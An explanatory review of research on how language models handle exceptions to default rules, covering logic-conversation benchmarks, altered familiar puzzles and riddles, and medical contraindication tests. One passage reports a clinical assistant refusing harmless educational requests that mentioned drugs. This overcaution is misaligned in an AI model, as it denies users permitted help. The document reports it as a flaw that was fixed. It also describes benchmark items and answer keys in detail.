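In real use, the fact that triggers an exception often arrives after the model has already answered. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with a program that generates conversations. In a simplified example with invented words, the model is first told that kitylus are normally atool and that Deraw is a kitylu, and is asked whether Deraw is atool. In the next message, it is told that Deraw is an exception and is asked again. Later messages may confirm the rule, defeat it, restore an earlier conclusion or add something irrelevant.

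The program stores the rules and facts as a network of links. After each message, it follows the links to compute whether the answer is yes, no or unknown, so nobody has to label the questions. The main set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. A third use chains of default rules, sometimes with sources of differing reliability. The rest involve inheritance, in which members of a class get its properties unless something blocks them.

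**The bias gap.** Sadhu and colleagues select the messages that arrive just after the model has answered "yes". Some of these messages support the conclusion and others defeat it. The bias gap is the difference in accuracy:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting messages − accuracy after defeating messages

The odds ratio compares the same two accuracies as odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones:

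odds ratio = (right ÷ wrong after supporting messages) ÷ (right ÷ wrong after defeating messages)

On default rules, GPT-5.1 was 97.0% accurate after supporting messages and 3.5% accurate after defeating ones, a bias gap of 93.5 points. The odds of a correct answer were about 32.3 to 1 after supporting messages and 0.036 to 1 after defeating ones. The odds ratio is 891, where 1 would mean no difference.

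| Model | Gap, default rules | Odds ratio | Gap, inheritance | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 891 | 0.25 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26.5 | 0.00 | undefined |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 93.3 | 0.30 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 72.7 | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 13.2 | 0.36 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 2.8 | 0.48 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 18.1 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.08 | 2.9 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
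| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.01 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 16.7 |

The gap is easier to interpret than the odds ratio. Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-12B have nearly the same gap on default rules, but their odds ratios are 18.1 and 2.9, because small differences in accuracy near 100% produce large differences in odds. The odds ratio for GPT-5-mini on inheritance is undefined because the model made no errors after supporting messages.

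Accuracy after a defeating message is the share of exceptions that the model caught, so GPT-5.1 missed 96.5% of them. This failure doesn't show in its accuracy on default rules, which was 64.3% on the easy questions and 55.1% on the hard ones.

Sadhu and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. The gap alone cannot establish this bias, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would be correct after every supporting message and incorrect after every defeating one, giving it the maximum gap of 1. The messages selected also depend on each model's own earlier answers, so the models are not compared on the same messages.

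Irrelevant messages help distinguish a model that resists changing its answer from one that is confused. Some messages in the inheritance conversations concern a different branch of the hierarchy, and a model that changes its answer because of them has made a false exception. Llama-3.1-8B did so more than a third of the time, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B. In signal detection terms, GPT-5.1 seems to have a high criterion, meaning that it needs strong evidence before it changes its answer.

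Llama-3.1-70B made another kind of error. When a conclusion had already been defeated and an irrelevant but negative-sounding message followed, it classified the message as weakening the conclusion further 83.9% of the time, apparently because of the negative wording.

In the conversations about default rules, a second question asked whether the latest message strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. After messages that defeated the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakened" 95.4% of the time but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. These models seem to recognize that the message weakens the conclusion without changing their answer.

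There are two reasons for caution. In ordinary English, evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, as in Allaway and McKeown's questions, so "weakened" and "yes" do not strictly contradict each other. The model also answered the question about the conclusion first, so it might have noticed the weakening only afterwards.

Sadhu and colleagues tested the effect of question order by asking about the effect first. Gemma-4-31B's share of correct "weakened" labels fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80.3% to 41.4%. Answering the question about the conclusion first had apparently helped these models label the message. Most models also revised their conclusions less often in the new order. Gemma-4-MoE's gap rose from about zero to 0.26, so its apparent lack of bias depended on question order.

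Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, cut Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 0.67 to 0.01. This is the opposite of what Kirkpatrick and Sterken found for most of their models. Training may explain the difference, because Qwen3 learned to use this mode, while most of the earlier models were only following an instruction to explain themselves. The tasks also differ. Written steps probably help more with working through several messages to see which rules still apply than with making a one-step judgement. But thinking does not always remove the gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 0.67 on default rules.

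### Writing the exception rule

Other tests give a model the default and the cases that violate it, and the model has to work out the exception itself. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) contains 600 such puzzles. Each has several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, described only by abstract properties and relations. In an everyday version, office workers who report to a manager might normally have a key. Ann reports to a manager in one office but has no key, and the same is true of Carl in another. The model has to write a single rule that covers both people, such as "a person is an exception if they share a desk with someone".

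Batzoglou checks the rule with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The program substitutes the model's rule for the word "abnormal" in the default and tests whether the default then holds in every world. A rule that makes every object an exception would always pass, so Batzoglou also counts the exceptions in each world and subtracts the smallest number that would make the default hold there if exceptions could be chosen individually. This minimum was one or two objects per world when Batzoglou generated the puzzles, so even one extra exception is a large increase over it.

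In some puzzles, the model sees every fact. In others, some relations are unknown, and the rule has to work either for at least one way of filling in the missing facts or for all of them. Eleven models were tested between January and March 2026. Each was then tested on five worlds per puzzle that it had not seen when writing its rule.

| Model | Rule works in the worlds shown | Rule works in new worlds | Extra exceptions per world shown | Average length of rule |
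|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 62% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 70% | 1.30 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 81% | 1.55 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 82% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 25% | 0.42 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 19% | 3.04 | 6.9 |

Length is the number of symbols in the rule, and the columns for length and extra exceptions cover only rules that worked in the worlds shown. GPT-5.4 wrote rules that marked few unnecessary exceptions, but they were about five times as long as those of the other strong models and mostly failed in new worlds. Its rules often seem to list the features of the particular exceptions shown. Across the models, rules no longer than the one Batzoglou used to build the puzzle still worked in new worlds 85% of the time, while longer rules did so 28% of the time.

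A rule misses an exception when it leaves out an object that breaks the default, and it makes false exceptions when it covers too many objects. Counting exceptions above the minimum overstates the false ones, because the solver that finds the minimum can pick exceptions one by one, while a model has to describe them all with one rule. Batzoglou's own rules exceeded the minimum by about 0.54 exceptions per world, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked only about half an exception more than those rules did.

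How rules failed depended on which facts the model was given. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given every fact, 87% of its rules worked in new worlds, but they marked about 1.3 more unnecessary exceptions per world than before. When the rules had to work for every way of filling in missing facts, 49% held up, and the failures were more often missed exceptions than false exceptions.

### The contested answer key

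Z3 can check whether a rule is consistent with a world, but no program can settle what a sensible person should conclude from "Dogs are hairy". According to Kirkpatrick and Sterken, people in experiments often resist applying a default to an individual that breaks another default. For example, Fido has three legs, which breaks the default that dogs have four. The expected answer is that Fido is hairy, but a cautious person might reason that a dog unusual in one way may be unusual in others.

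Logicians also disagree about whether an exceptional member of a class keeps the class's other default properties. Some systems do not support the conclusion that penguins have wings, because penguins are already exceptional birds. Critics regard this as a defect and call it the drowning problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals under which the answer depends on whether the two properties are related. Flying and strong flight muscles are causally linked, so a bird that lacks one may well lack the other, but a missing leg has little bearing on whether an animal has fur.

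The pattern about Mary's driving license is also doubtful, even though Kirkpatrick and Sterken count it as uncontroversial. Suppose that 90% of the people in a town are adults, that 80% of adults have a license, and that no child does. Among 100 people, 18 adults and 10 children have no license. Mary is therefore more likely to be an adult than a child, so "no" is the better answer. With few enough adults in the town, "yes" would be right. A model that answers "no" may be reasoning well about a world in which most people are adults.

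Sometimes the right answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. In an extended Nixon diamond, Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active. Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so he may be a dove or a hawk, but he seems to be politically active either way. The philosopher John Horty argues that we should accept such a conclusion when an error would have minor consequences and avoid it when the consequences would be serious. Kirkpatrick and Sterken left this pattern out of their main score, along with a weaker version of the penguin example in which the narrower class only normally belongs to the wider one.

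People's inferences sometimes match the textbook. Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter ran four experiments on three basic rules of default reasoning and found relatively good agreement between people's inferences and the theory, according to the abstract of their 2005 paper on PhilArchive. There is also little dispute about the cases most relevant to exceptions. No serious account lets a default override the stated fact that Tweety doesn't fly, and it is nearly as well accepted that a rule about penguins takes priority over a rule about birds. Low scores on those patterns are strong evidence that a model missed the exception, whereas on Fido or Mary they may only mean that it read the question differently.

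The same doubt applies to the answers Sadhu and colleagues computed. They adopted one theory of inheritance and acknowledge that people might reason differently. Neither they nor Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave their questions to human participants, so neither test has a human score to compare with the models' scores.

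## Familiar problems with one condition changed

Puzzles about invented creatures test whether a model can follow a stated exception, but the model has no well-known solution to fall back on. To test whether a model falls back on one, researchers can take a problem that it has almost certainly seen in training, change one condition so that the well-known answer is wrong, and see whether the model gives that answer anyway. The well-known solution is the default, the changed condition is the trigger, and the original and altered problems are paired cases. A model that gives the old answer to the altered problem has missed the exception.

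An early example is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the ground rules of eleven familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which base 9 writes as 10, and the carried 1 turns 2 + 6 into another nine. GPT-4 and the other models did much worse under the changed rules, although they did not fail completely. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule, so they could distinguish misunderstanding a rule from failing to apply it. Later tests mostly keep the ordinary rules and change a single detail in a problem.

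### Rabbits that cannot breed

One altered problem in ReasoningTrap, Jang and colleagues' test set, starts from Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the classic version, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, and no rabbit dies. Each month's total is the previous month's total plus one new pair for each pair alive the month before that, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 in the twelfth month.

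In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the answer is one pair in every month. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci numbers. Newborn rabbits are temporarily infertile in the classic puzzle, so this assumption restored the original problem.

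Jang and colleagues describe three ways a model can fail to follow a condition in the problem. It may keep reinterpreting the condition instead of accepting its plain meaning, as seems to have happened with the rabbits. It may treat the condition as a typing or translation error. One model was told directly that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic about moving discs between pegs, but treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. A model may also follow only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

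### Writing and checking the altered problems

ReasoningTrap has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics, GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 90 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 130 from MATH500, a collection of competition questions. Another model, o4-mini, checked that each version was consistent and solvable and that its solution differed from the original's. A person with mathematical training reviewed the versions that passed, and 34 of the 450 AIME versions and 50 of the 650 MATH500 versions were kept. The puzzles are variations on ten classics, and most of the variations are trivial to solve. One states that 12 coins are identical, then asks which is heavier.

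Even this filtering let errors through. Of the six mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples, three have faulty answer keys:

- One asks for every *x* that makes (*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) equal to 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- One asks for the least value of *a* + *b* where *b* must be greater than 1. There is no least value, because *b* can always be a little closer to 1.
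- One uses each digit from 1 to 9 once, with six consecutive digits in the numerator of a fraction, and asks for its smallest positive value. The key gives 1/36, but using 1 to 6 in the numerator gives (2·3·5 − 1·4·6) / (7·8·9), which is 1/84.

Six samples are too few to estimate the whole set's error rate, but they are reason to distrust its absolute scores. Comparisons between models that answered the same questions are safer, because the faulty answer keys affect all of them.

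### Measuring the pull of the old solution

A wrong answer does not show whether the model drifted back to the familiar solution or made some unrelated mistake. Jang and colleagues therefore compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with two reference texts, the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. They used an OpenAI model to convert every text into a list of numbers that represents its content. The cosine similarity of two such lists is higher the more alike the texts are. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

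contamination ratio = (1/*p*) Σ [cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*_orig) > cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*_mod)]

Here *p* is the number of paragraphs, *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th paragraph, and *r*_orig and *r*_mod are the solutions to the original and altered problems. The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 60%.

Among answers whose reasoning registered the changed condition, accuracy stayed about the same up to a ratio of roughly 40% and then fell sharply. A model can therefore consider the familiar method and still recover. When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the ratio tended to rise as their reasoning went on. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent trend.

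The ratio measures resemblance, not agreement, so a paragraph saying that the Fibonacci sequence does not apply because these rabbits cannot breed may still be closer to the original solution, which also discusses the sequence. Part of the rise may also come from length alone, since many altered problems have solutions of only a line or two, and long mathematical reasoning of any kind may resemble the longer original solution more.

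### Puzzles and riddles that models have memorized

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (*PHANTOM RECALL*, 2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles and gave them to eleven models. The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, the best of them, OpenAI's o3, got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five open models scored between 22% and 50%.

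One variant alters a riddle in which a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns and a room of hungry lions. In the usual version the lions have not eaten for three years, so they are dead. In the variant they have not eaten for three days. A model still chose the lions, reasoning that they could not survive that long and would be dead or too weak to attack. That reasoning solves the usual riddle but is false for three days, whichever room is safest.

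Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split each reasoning step into a premise and a conclusion to find where errors occurred. A wrong conclusion is a deductive failure if the premise was correct and a compounded failure if the premise was also wrong. Occasionally, a wrong premise leads to a right conclusion by luck. In the open models, 46–51% of steps were sound, and 25–35% were deductive or compounded failures. The most common faults in premises were too little evidence for the conclusion (24–27%), an assumption the puzzle did not support (21–23%) and distortion of the stated facts (18–22%). These figures come from an automatic classifier that agreed with human annotators 71% of the time, so differences of a few points between categories mean little.

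A stricter prompt helped somewhat. Its instructions were to read the puzzle twice, solve it step by step, check the answer, and not use memorized solutions, unstated assumptions or "standard" interpretations. The five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points, and the best of them rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. Even with explicit instructions against the mistake being tested, that model still got more than four in ten variants wrong.

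*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that memory causes the errors. It pairs 30 genuine riddles with versions that have the trick removed. In one genuine riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday because three days have passed.

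Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, so their pair accuracy must lie between about 36% and 51%. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Models default to a trick answer when text looks like a riddle, whereas people miss genuine riddles because they default to taking the question literally.

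Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorized a riddle better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. The frequency hypothesis predicts this, since the same memory helps with the default and hurts with the exception. All nine models ran without extended thinking, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved most of the altered riddles.

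### When the question leaves the condition out

In the tests above, the changed condition appears in the text. *BrainBench* has 100 questions in 20 categories, and one category depends on unstated physical facts. For example, a boat owner asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore, where the boat needs to be repaired. The owner has to sail, because the boat must be at the dock. Eight models averaged 40% on this category, which tied for the lowest average of any category. GPT-4o and its smaller version got none of these questions right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. The best score across all categories was 80.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

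*BrainBench* reports ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Each category has five questions, so a model's category score is based on only 15 answers, and a single answer changes it by 6.7 percentage points. The set also has no matching questions in which walking is right, so the scores would not reveal a model that always recommends the vehicle.

Replies to the car wash question show that a model can look for an exception and find the wrong one. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the model called the question trickier than it sounds, then recommended walking the 50 metres rather than driving unless the user had trouble walking.

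A different prompt can correct the model's answer to this particular question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no extra instructions, it never recommended driving. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering led it to recommend driving 85% of the time, while adding details such as where the car was parked raised the rate only to 30%. Writing down the task probably helps because it makes the model state the goal, a clean car, before it compares ways of travelling.

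The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instruction worked in all 100 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it stood alone. When it was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it worked in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. Both studies used one question and did not check whether the model would still recommend walking when the car could stay at home. Li and colleagues ran that kind of check on another prompt, which had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions with hidden constraints by nine points. The prompt did not make the model any better at telling those questions from ones without the constraint.

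### The newest models on easy questions

The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. More than half of the questions involve an image.

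The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score, the chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, four to each question in a family. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question and calculated this chance from them. If *c* of the six are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

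where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. The family's score is the product of this value over its four questions. The score is severe, since one wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts it to 5/15, or a third, and three wrong answers to the same question cut it to zero.

A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did better than that because their errors clustered. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times.

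This score measures reliability and gives little evidence about exceptions, because the variants only rename things, reorder clauses or change visual details. The wrong answers are more relevant. In 8% of them, about 0.8% of all answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models of this generation therefore still make the error, but it causes few of their failures on easy questions.

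The 8% is a share of errors, not the rate at which models make this mistake when a question allows it. Most of the questions have no famous version to return to, so models must make the mistake more often on the ones that do. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned the labels after reading one failed answer per model and question, although a second model mostly agreed with it on the causes. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions.

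### Does longer reasoning help?

Jang and colleagues found that long reasoning mostly hurts. The table gives plain accuracy on their altered problems, first without long reasoning and then with it. The first four rows compare two modes of the same model, and the last two compare a model with a separate version trained to reason.

| Model | AIME | MATH500 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% → 30% | 47% → 31% | 68% → 37% |
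| Qwen3-235B | 43% → 21% | 54% → 23% | 65% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% → 47% | 36% → 32% | 73% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% → 46% | 50% → 48% | 66% → 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 46% → 40% | 47% → 38% | 54% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 46% → 42% | 41% → 35% | 30% → 38% |

The margins of error are 3 to 8 points, so only the large drops are reliable. Both Qwen3 models had large drops everywhere, and Claude had them only on the puzzles.

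Longer reasoning can hurt a model on altered problems while helping it on the originals. With its usual long reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original AIME problems and 30% of the altered ones. When Jang and colleagues cut its reasoning off after 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it solved 51% of the altered problems but only 29% of the originals. But OpenAI's o4-mini did better with more reasoning, rising from 27% to 39% on the altered MATH500 problems when it moved from low to high reasoning effort.

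Other studies found gains from reasoning. In *BrainBench*, extended thinking added about three points to each of two models' scores. It seemed to help with social hints and hurt with physics, but GPT-5.4's 27-point drop in physics is a difference of four answers. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o, but those two models differ in much more than reasoning.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested nested sentences whose grammar contradicts ordinary expectations, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Reasoning versions of the models were more accurate, though in their written reasoning they sometimes still favored the plausible reading over the grammatical one.

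The newest models usually gained as well. On Kelly and colleagues' stricter family score, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions when its effort went from low to high, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images. Over the whole test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon's score did not change.

Differences in the type of problem may explain much of the disagreement. Most of Jang and colleagues' altered problems are easier than the originals and can be solved in a few lines. Each paragraph a model writes beyond that is another chance to return to the familiar method. Most of the text questions in *Humanity's First Exam* call for careful steps, such as sorting a list or following a format, and have no memorized solution.

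Qwen3-32B shows both effects. Extended thinking nearly removed the model's tendency to keep an old conclusion in the conversations Sadhu and colleagues generated, which required it to track exceptions among invented facts. Extended thinking also nearly halved the model's accuracy on the altered puzzles. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the newer models' training may also have weakened their habit of returning to a known solution.

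### Could the odd condition be a typing error?

A model that ignores a strange condition may be making a sensible guess about what the user meant. People do mistype well-known puzzles, and few have any reason to ask about permanently infertile rabbits. Suppose that a share *s* of the people asking about a puzzle mean the usual version, and that a fraction *e* of them mistype it in exactly the way that produces the altered text. If everyone else means the altered version and types it correctly, then

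odds that the user meant the usual version = *se* / (1 − *s*)

If 99% of people asking a question mean the usual version, and one in 1,000 of them writes the changed condition by mistake, the odds that a question with the changed condition was meant as the usual version are about 0.1. The literal reading is then ten times as likely. If all but one in 100,000 mean the usual version and the error rate is the same, the odds are about 100, and the familiar answer is the better guess.

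Whether a model should follow the changed wording depends partly on how likely that wording is to be a slip. *PHANTOM RECALL* includes a variant that places three ants at the corners of a triangle and says that they "randomly pick the clockwise direction". If each ant chose its direction at random, the chance of a collision would be 3/4, since only two of the eight combinations avoid one. The expected answer is zero, because all the ants go the same way. But a random choice needs more than one option, so a model could reasonably read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A slip cannot explain a whole added sentence, such as an instruction to replace a 12-sided polygon with a triangle before solving.

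Jang and colleagues tested the objection by adding a note that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow it as written. Three versions of the note raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%. The best version matched the model's score without extended thinking. On the altered MATH500 problems, accuracy rose from 31% to at most 41%, still below the 47% it reached without thinking. Accuracy on the original problems hardly changed, so the note did not simply make the model more likely to depart from familiar solutions.

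The model's tendency to treat the question as unreliable therefore seems to explain a good part of the drop in its performance with long reasoning, more than Jang and colleagues acknowledge. But they also told the model in their note to follow instructions, so some of the gain may have come from that.

Human readers mostly took the altered riddles literally, which suggests that the questions did not look like mistakes. But people who do not know a riddle by heart have no old answer to fall back on, so the comparison with models favours them. Fascendini and colleagues argue that even if a model's guess is statistically rational, the model still has not checked whether the question contains a trick.

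Some variants have more than one defensible answer even without a typing error. In one, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting any fur wet, and the expected explanation is that the dog is bald. The automatic grader in *PHANTOM RECALL* had instructions to reject any other explanation, however plausible. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 such variants to narrow the possible answers. The rewritten dog puzzle asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This makes the scoring fairer but also gives the model the idea it was supposed to find.

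A model can avoid guessing by solving the problem as written and adding that the usual version has a different answer. Graders need a policy for such replies, because models differ in how often they hedge. Among the failures Kelly and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

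## Drug contraindications and when they stop applying

A contraindication is a condition that makes a drug too dangerous to give. Ciprofloxacin is a common antibiotic, but people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, should not take it because it can make the weakness worse. Prescribing the usual drug is the default, the contraindication is the exception, and the patient's disease triggers it.

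A well-known drug warning is also a default. It may apply only to patients in a certain age range or below a certain level of kidney function. If a patient only resembles the people at risk, the case is a near miss, and withholding the drug is a false exception. Some warnings have exemptions of their own, which makes them exception chains. A model that ignores an exemption has missed an exception, even though its answer looks cautious.

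A test made up only of dangerous prescriptions would reward a model that warns about everything. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a similar problem in a clinical assistant they built at the company TietAI. The assistant checked drugs against the patient's condition before writing documents such as discharge leaflets. For example, it would object to loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for a patient who also had a fever. When they extended the check to every kind of task, the assistant's score on a sample of 50 cases fell by 13.8 points because it refused harmless educational requests that mentioned drugs. They fixed this by limiting the check to documents that give patients medication instructions.

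### Turning recommendations into pairs

Hou and colleagues built MedPIC-Bench to test whether models both raise warnings and withdraw them. They started from published recommendations, including the Beers Criteria (an American list of drugs that are risky for older people), a similar list for children, and American and Australian guidance on medicines in pregnancy. They kept only the recommendations that depend on a stated fact about the patient.

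A language model then drafted a record for each rule, and people checked every field against the source. Each record lists the drug, the patients the rule covers, the deciding fact, the recommended action and any exceptions. For example, the rule for the painkiller tramadol recommends a lower dose for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 ml per minute.

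Scripts turned these records into 467 questions. Of these, 284 describe a single fixed case. The other 183 come from changing the deciding fact while keeping the question and the candidate drugs the same, and they include 89 linked pairs. The wrong options are drugs that do not trigger the rule being tested, and some questions also offer "None of the above". Experts reviewed every question and discarded those they could not agree on. Their initial agreement on question validity was 85.3%.

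Models answered the two questions of a pair separately, and an answer counted only if it contained exactly the right set of options.

### Raising and withdrawing warnings

The 28 models averaged 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed cases. Mean pair accuracy was 20.0%.

The models struggled mostly with withdrawing warnings. They averaged 37.1% when the changed fact meant that a warning no longer applied, compared with 57.7% when it meant that a warning did apply, which was not far below their score on fixed cases.

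| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Raising a warning | Withdrawing a warning | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
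| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Mean of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Twenty-five models were better at raising warnings than at withdrawing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was slightly better at withdrawing them, as were two small medical models that did badly at both. Judging by the published percentages, there were about 70 questions of each kind, so a single answer changes a model's score by about 1.4 percentage points.

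MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B with further medical training, scored about 22 points higher than the original both at raising warnings and at withdrawing them. The gap between the two skills therefore stayed at about 43 points.

Accuracy on the changed cases also varied widely with the kind of fact that decided them:

| Deciding fact | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 84.5% |
| Kidney function or dose threshold | 51.5% |
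| Age threshold | 46.8% |
| Another drug the patient takes | 39.1% |
| Several circumstances together | 37.7% |
| Another disease or condition | 30.0% |

Hou and colleagues explain that pregnancy questions often link one stated fact to a familiar prohibition, while models do poorly when a patient's details limit how far a warning applies. The question categories also differ in their drugs and answer options, so the type of fact may not be the only cause of the difference in performance.

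### The tramadol question

In one question, a 73-year-old man has chronic back pain that milder painkillers do not control. His creatinine clearance is 52 ml per minute. The task is to identify which drug needs a lower dose because of his kidney function, and the options are acetaminophen, codeine, hydrocodone, immediate-release tramadol and "None of the above".

The tramadol rule applies when clearance is below 30. The man's clearance is 52, so his case is a near miss and the expected answer is "None of the above". At a clearance of 25, the answer would be tramadol.

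Lingshu-32B, a medical model, cited the clearance of 52 and correctly wrote that the answer was "None of the above". It then extended the warning beyond its threshold, adding that patients with moderate kidney impairment should take less tramadol, and changed its answer to tramadol.

Of the wrong answers to questions that required withdrawing a warning, 85.6% included the changed fact and 69.8% kept the drug choice from before the change, so at least 55% did both. This resembles the logic tests in which models recognized that a message weakened a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway.

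The 85.6% figure probably overstates how often models understood the change, because a model can copy "creatinine clearance of 52" from the question without comparing it with 30. Counting how many answers state the threshold correctly would be a better test.

### The trouble with "None of the above"

When a warning no longer applies, often none of the listed drugs is correct, so the right answer becomes "None of the above". Models may do poorly on questions with that answer regardless of the subject.

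In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now right. The patient and the medical knowledge required stayed the same, but all six models did worse. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini, and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B, which dropped from 81% to 43%. The average gap between raising and withdrawing warnings in MedPIC-Bench is 20.6 points, within this range, so the answer format alone could explain it.

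*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that accuracy never exceeded 48.5% when "None of the above" was correct, except for two versions of ChatGPT-4o. Newer models still have the problem. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which had no correct diagnosis among the listed options. With "None of the above" added, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 4 of those 18 cases and in none of the other 52. Laya chose it at a higher rate when a correct diagnosis was listed (32 of 52 cases) than when none was (9 of 18).

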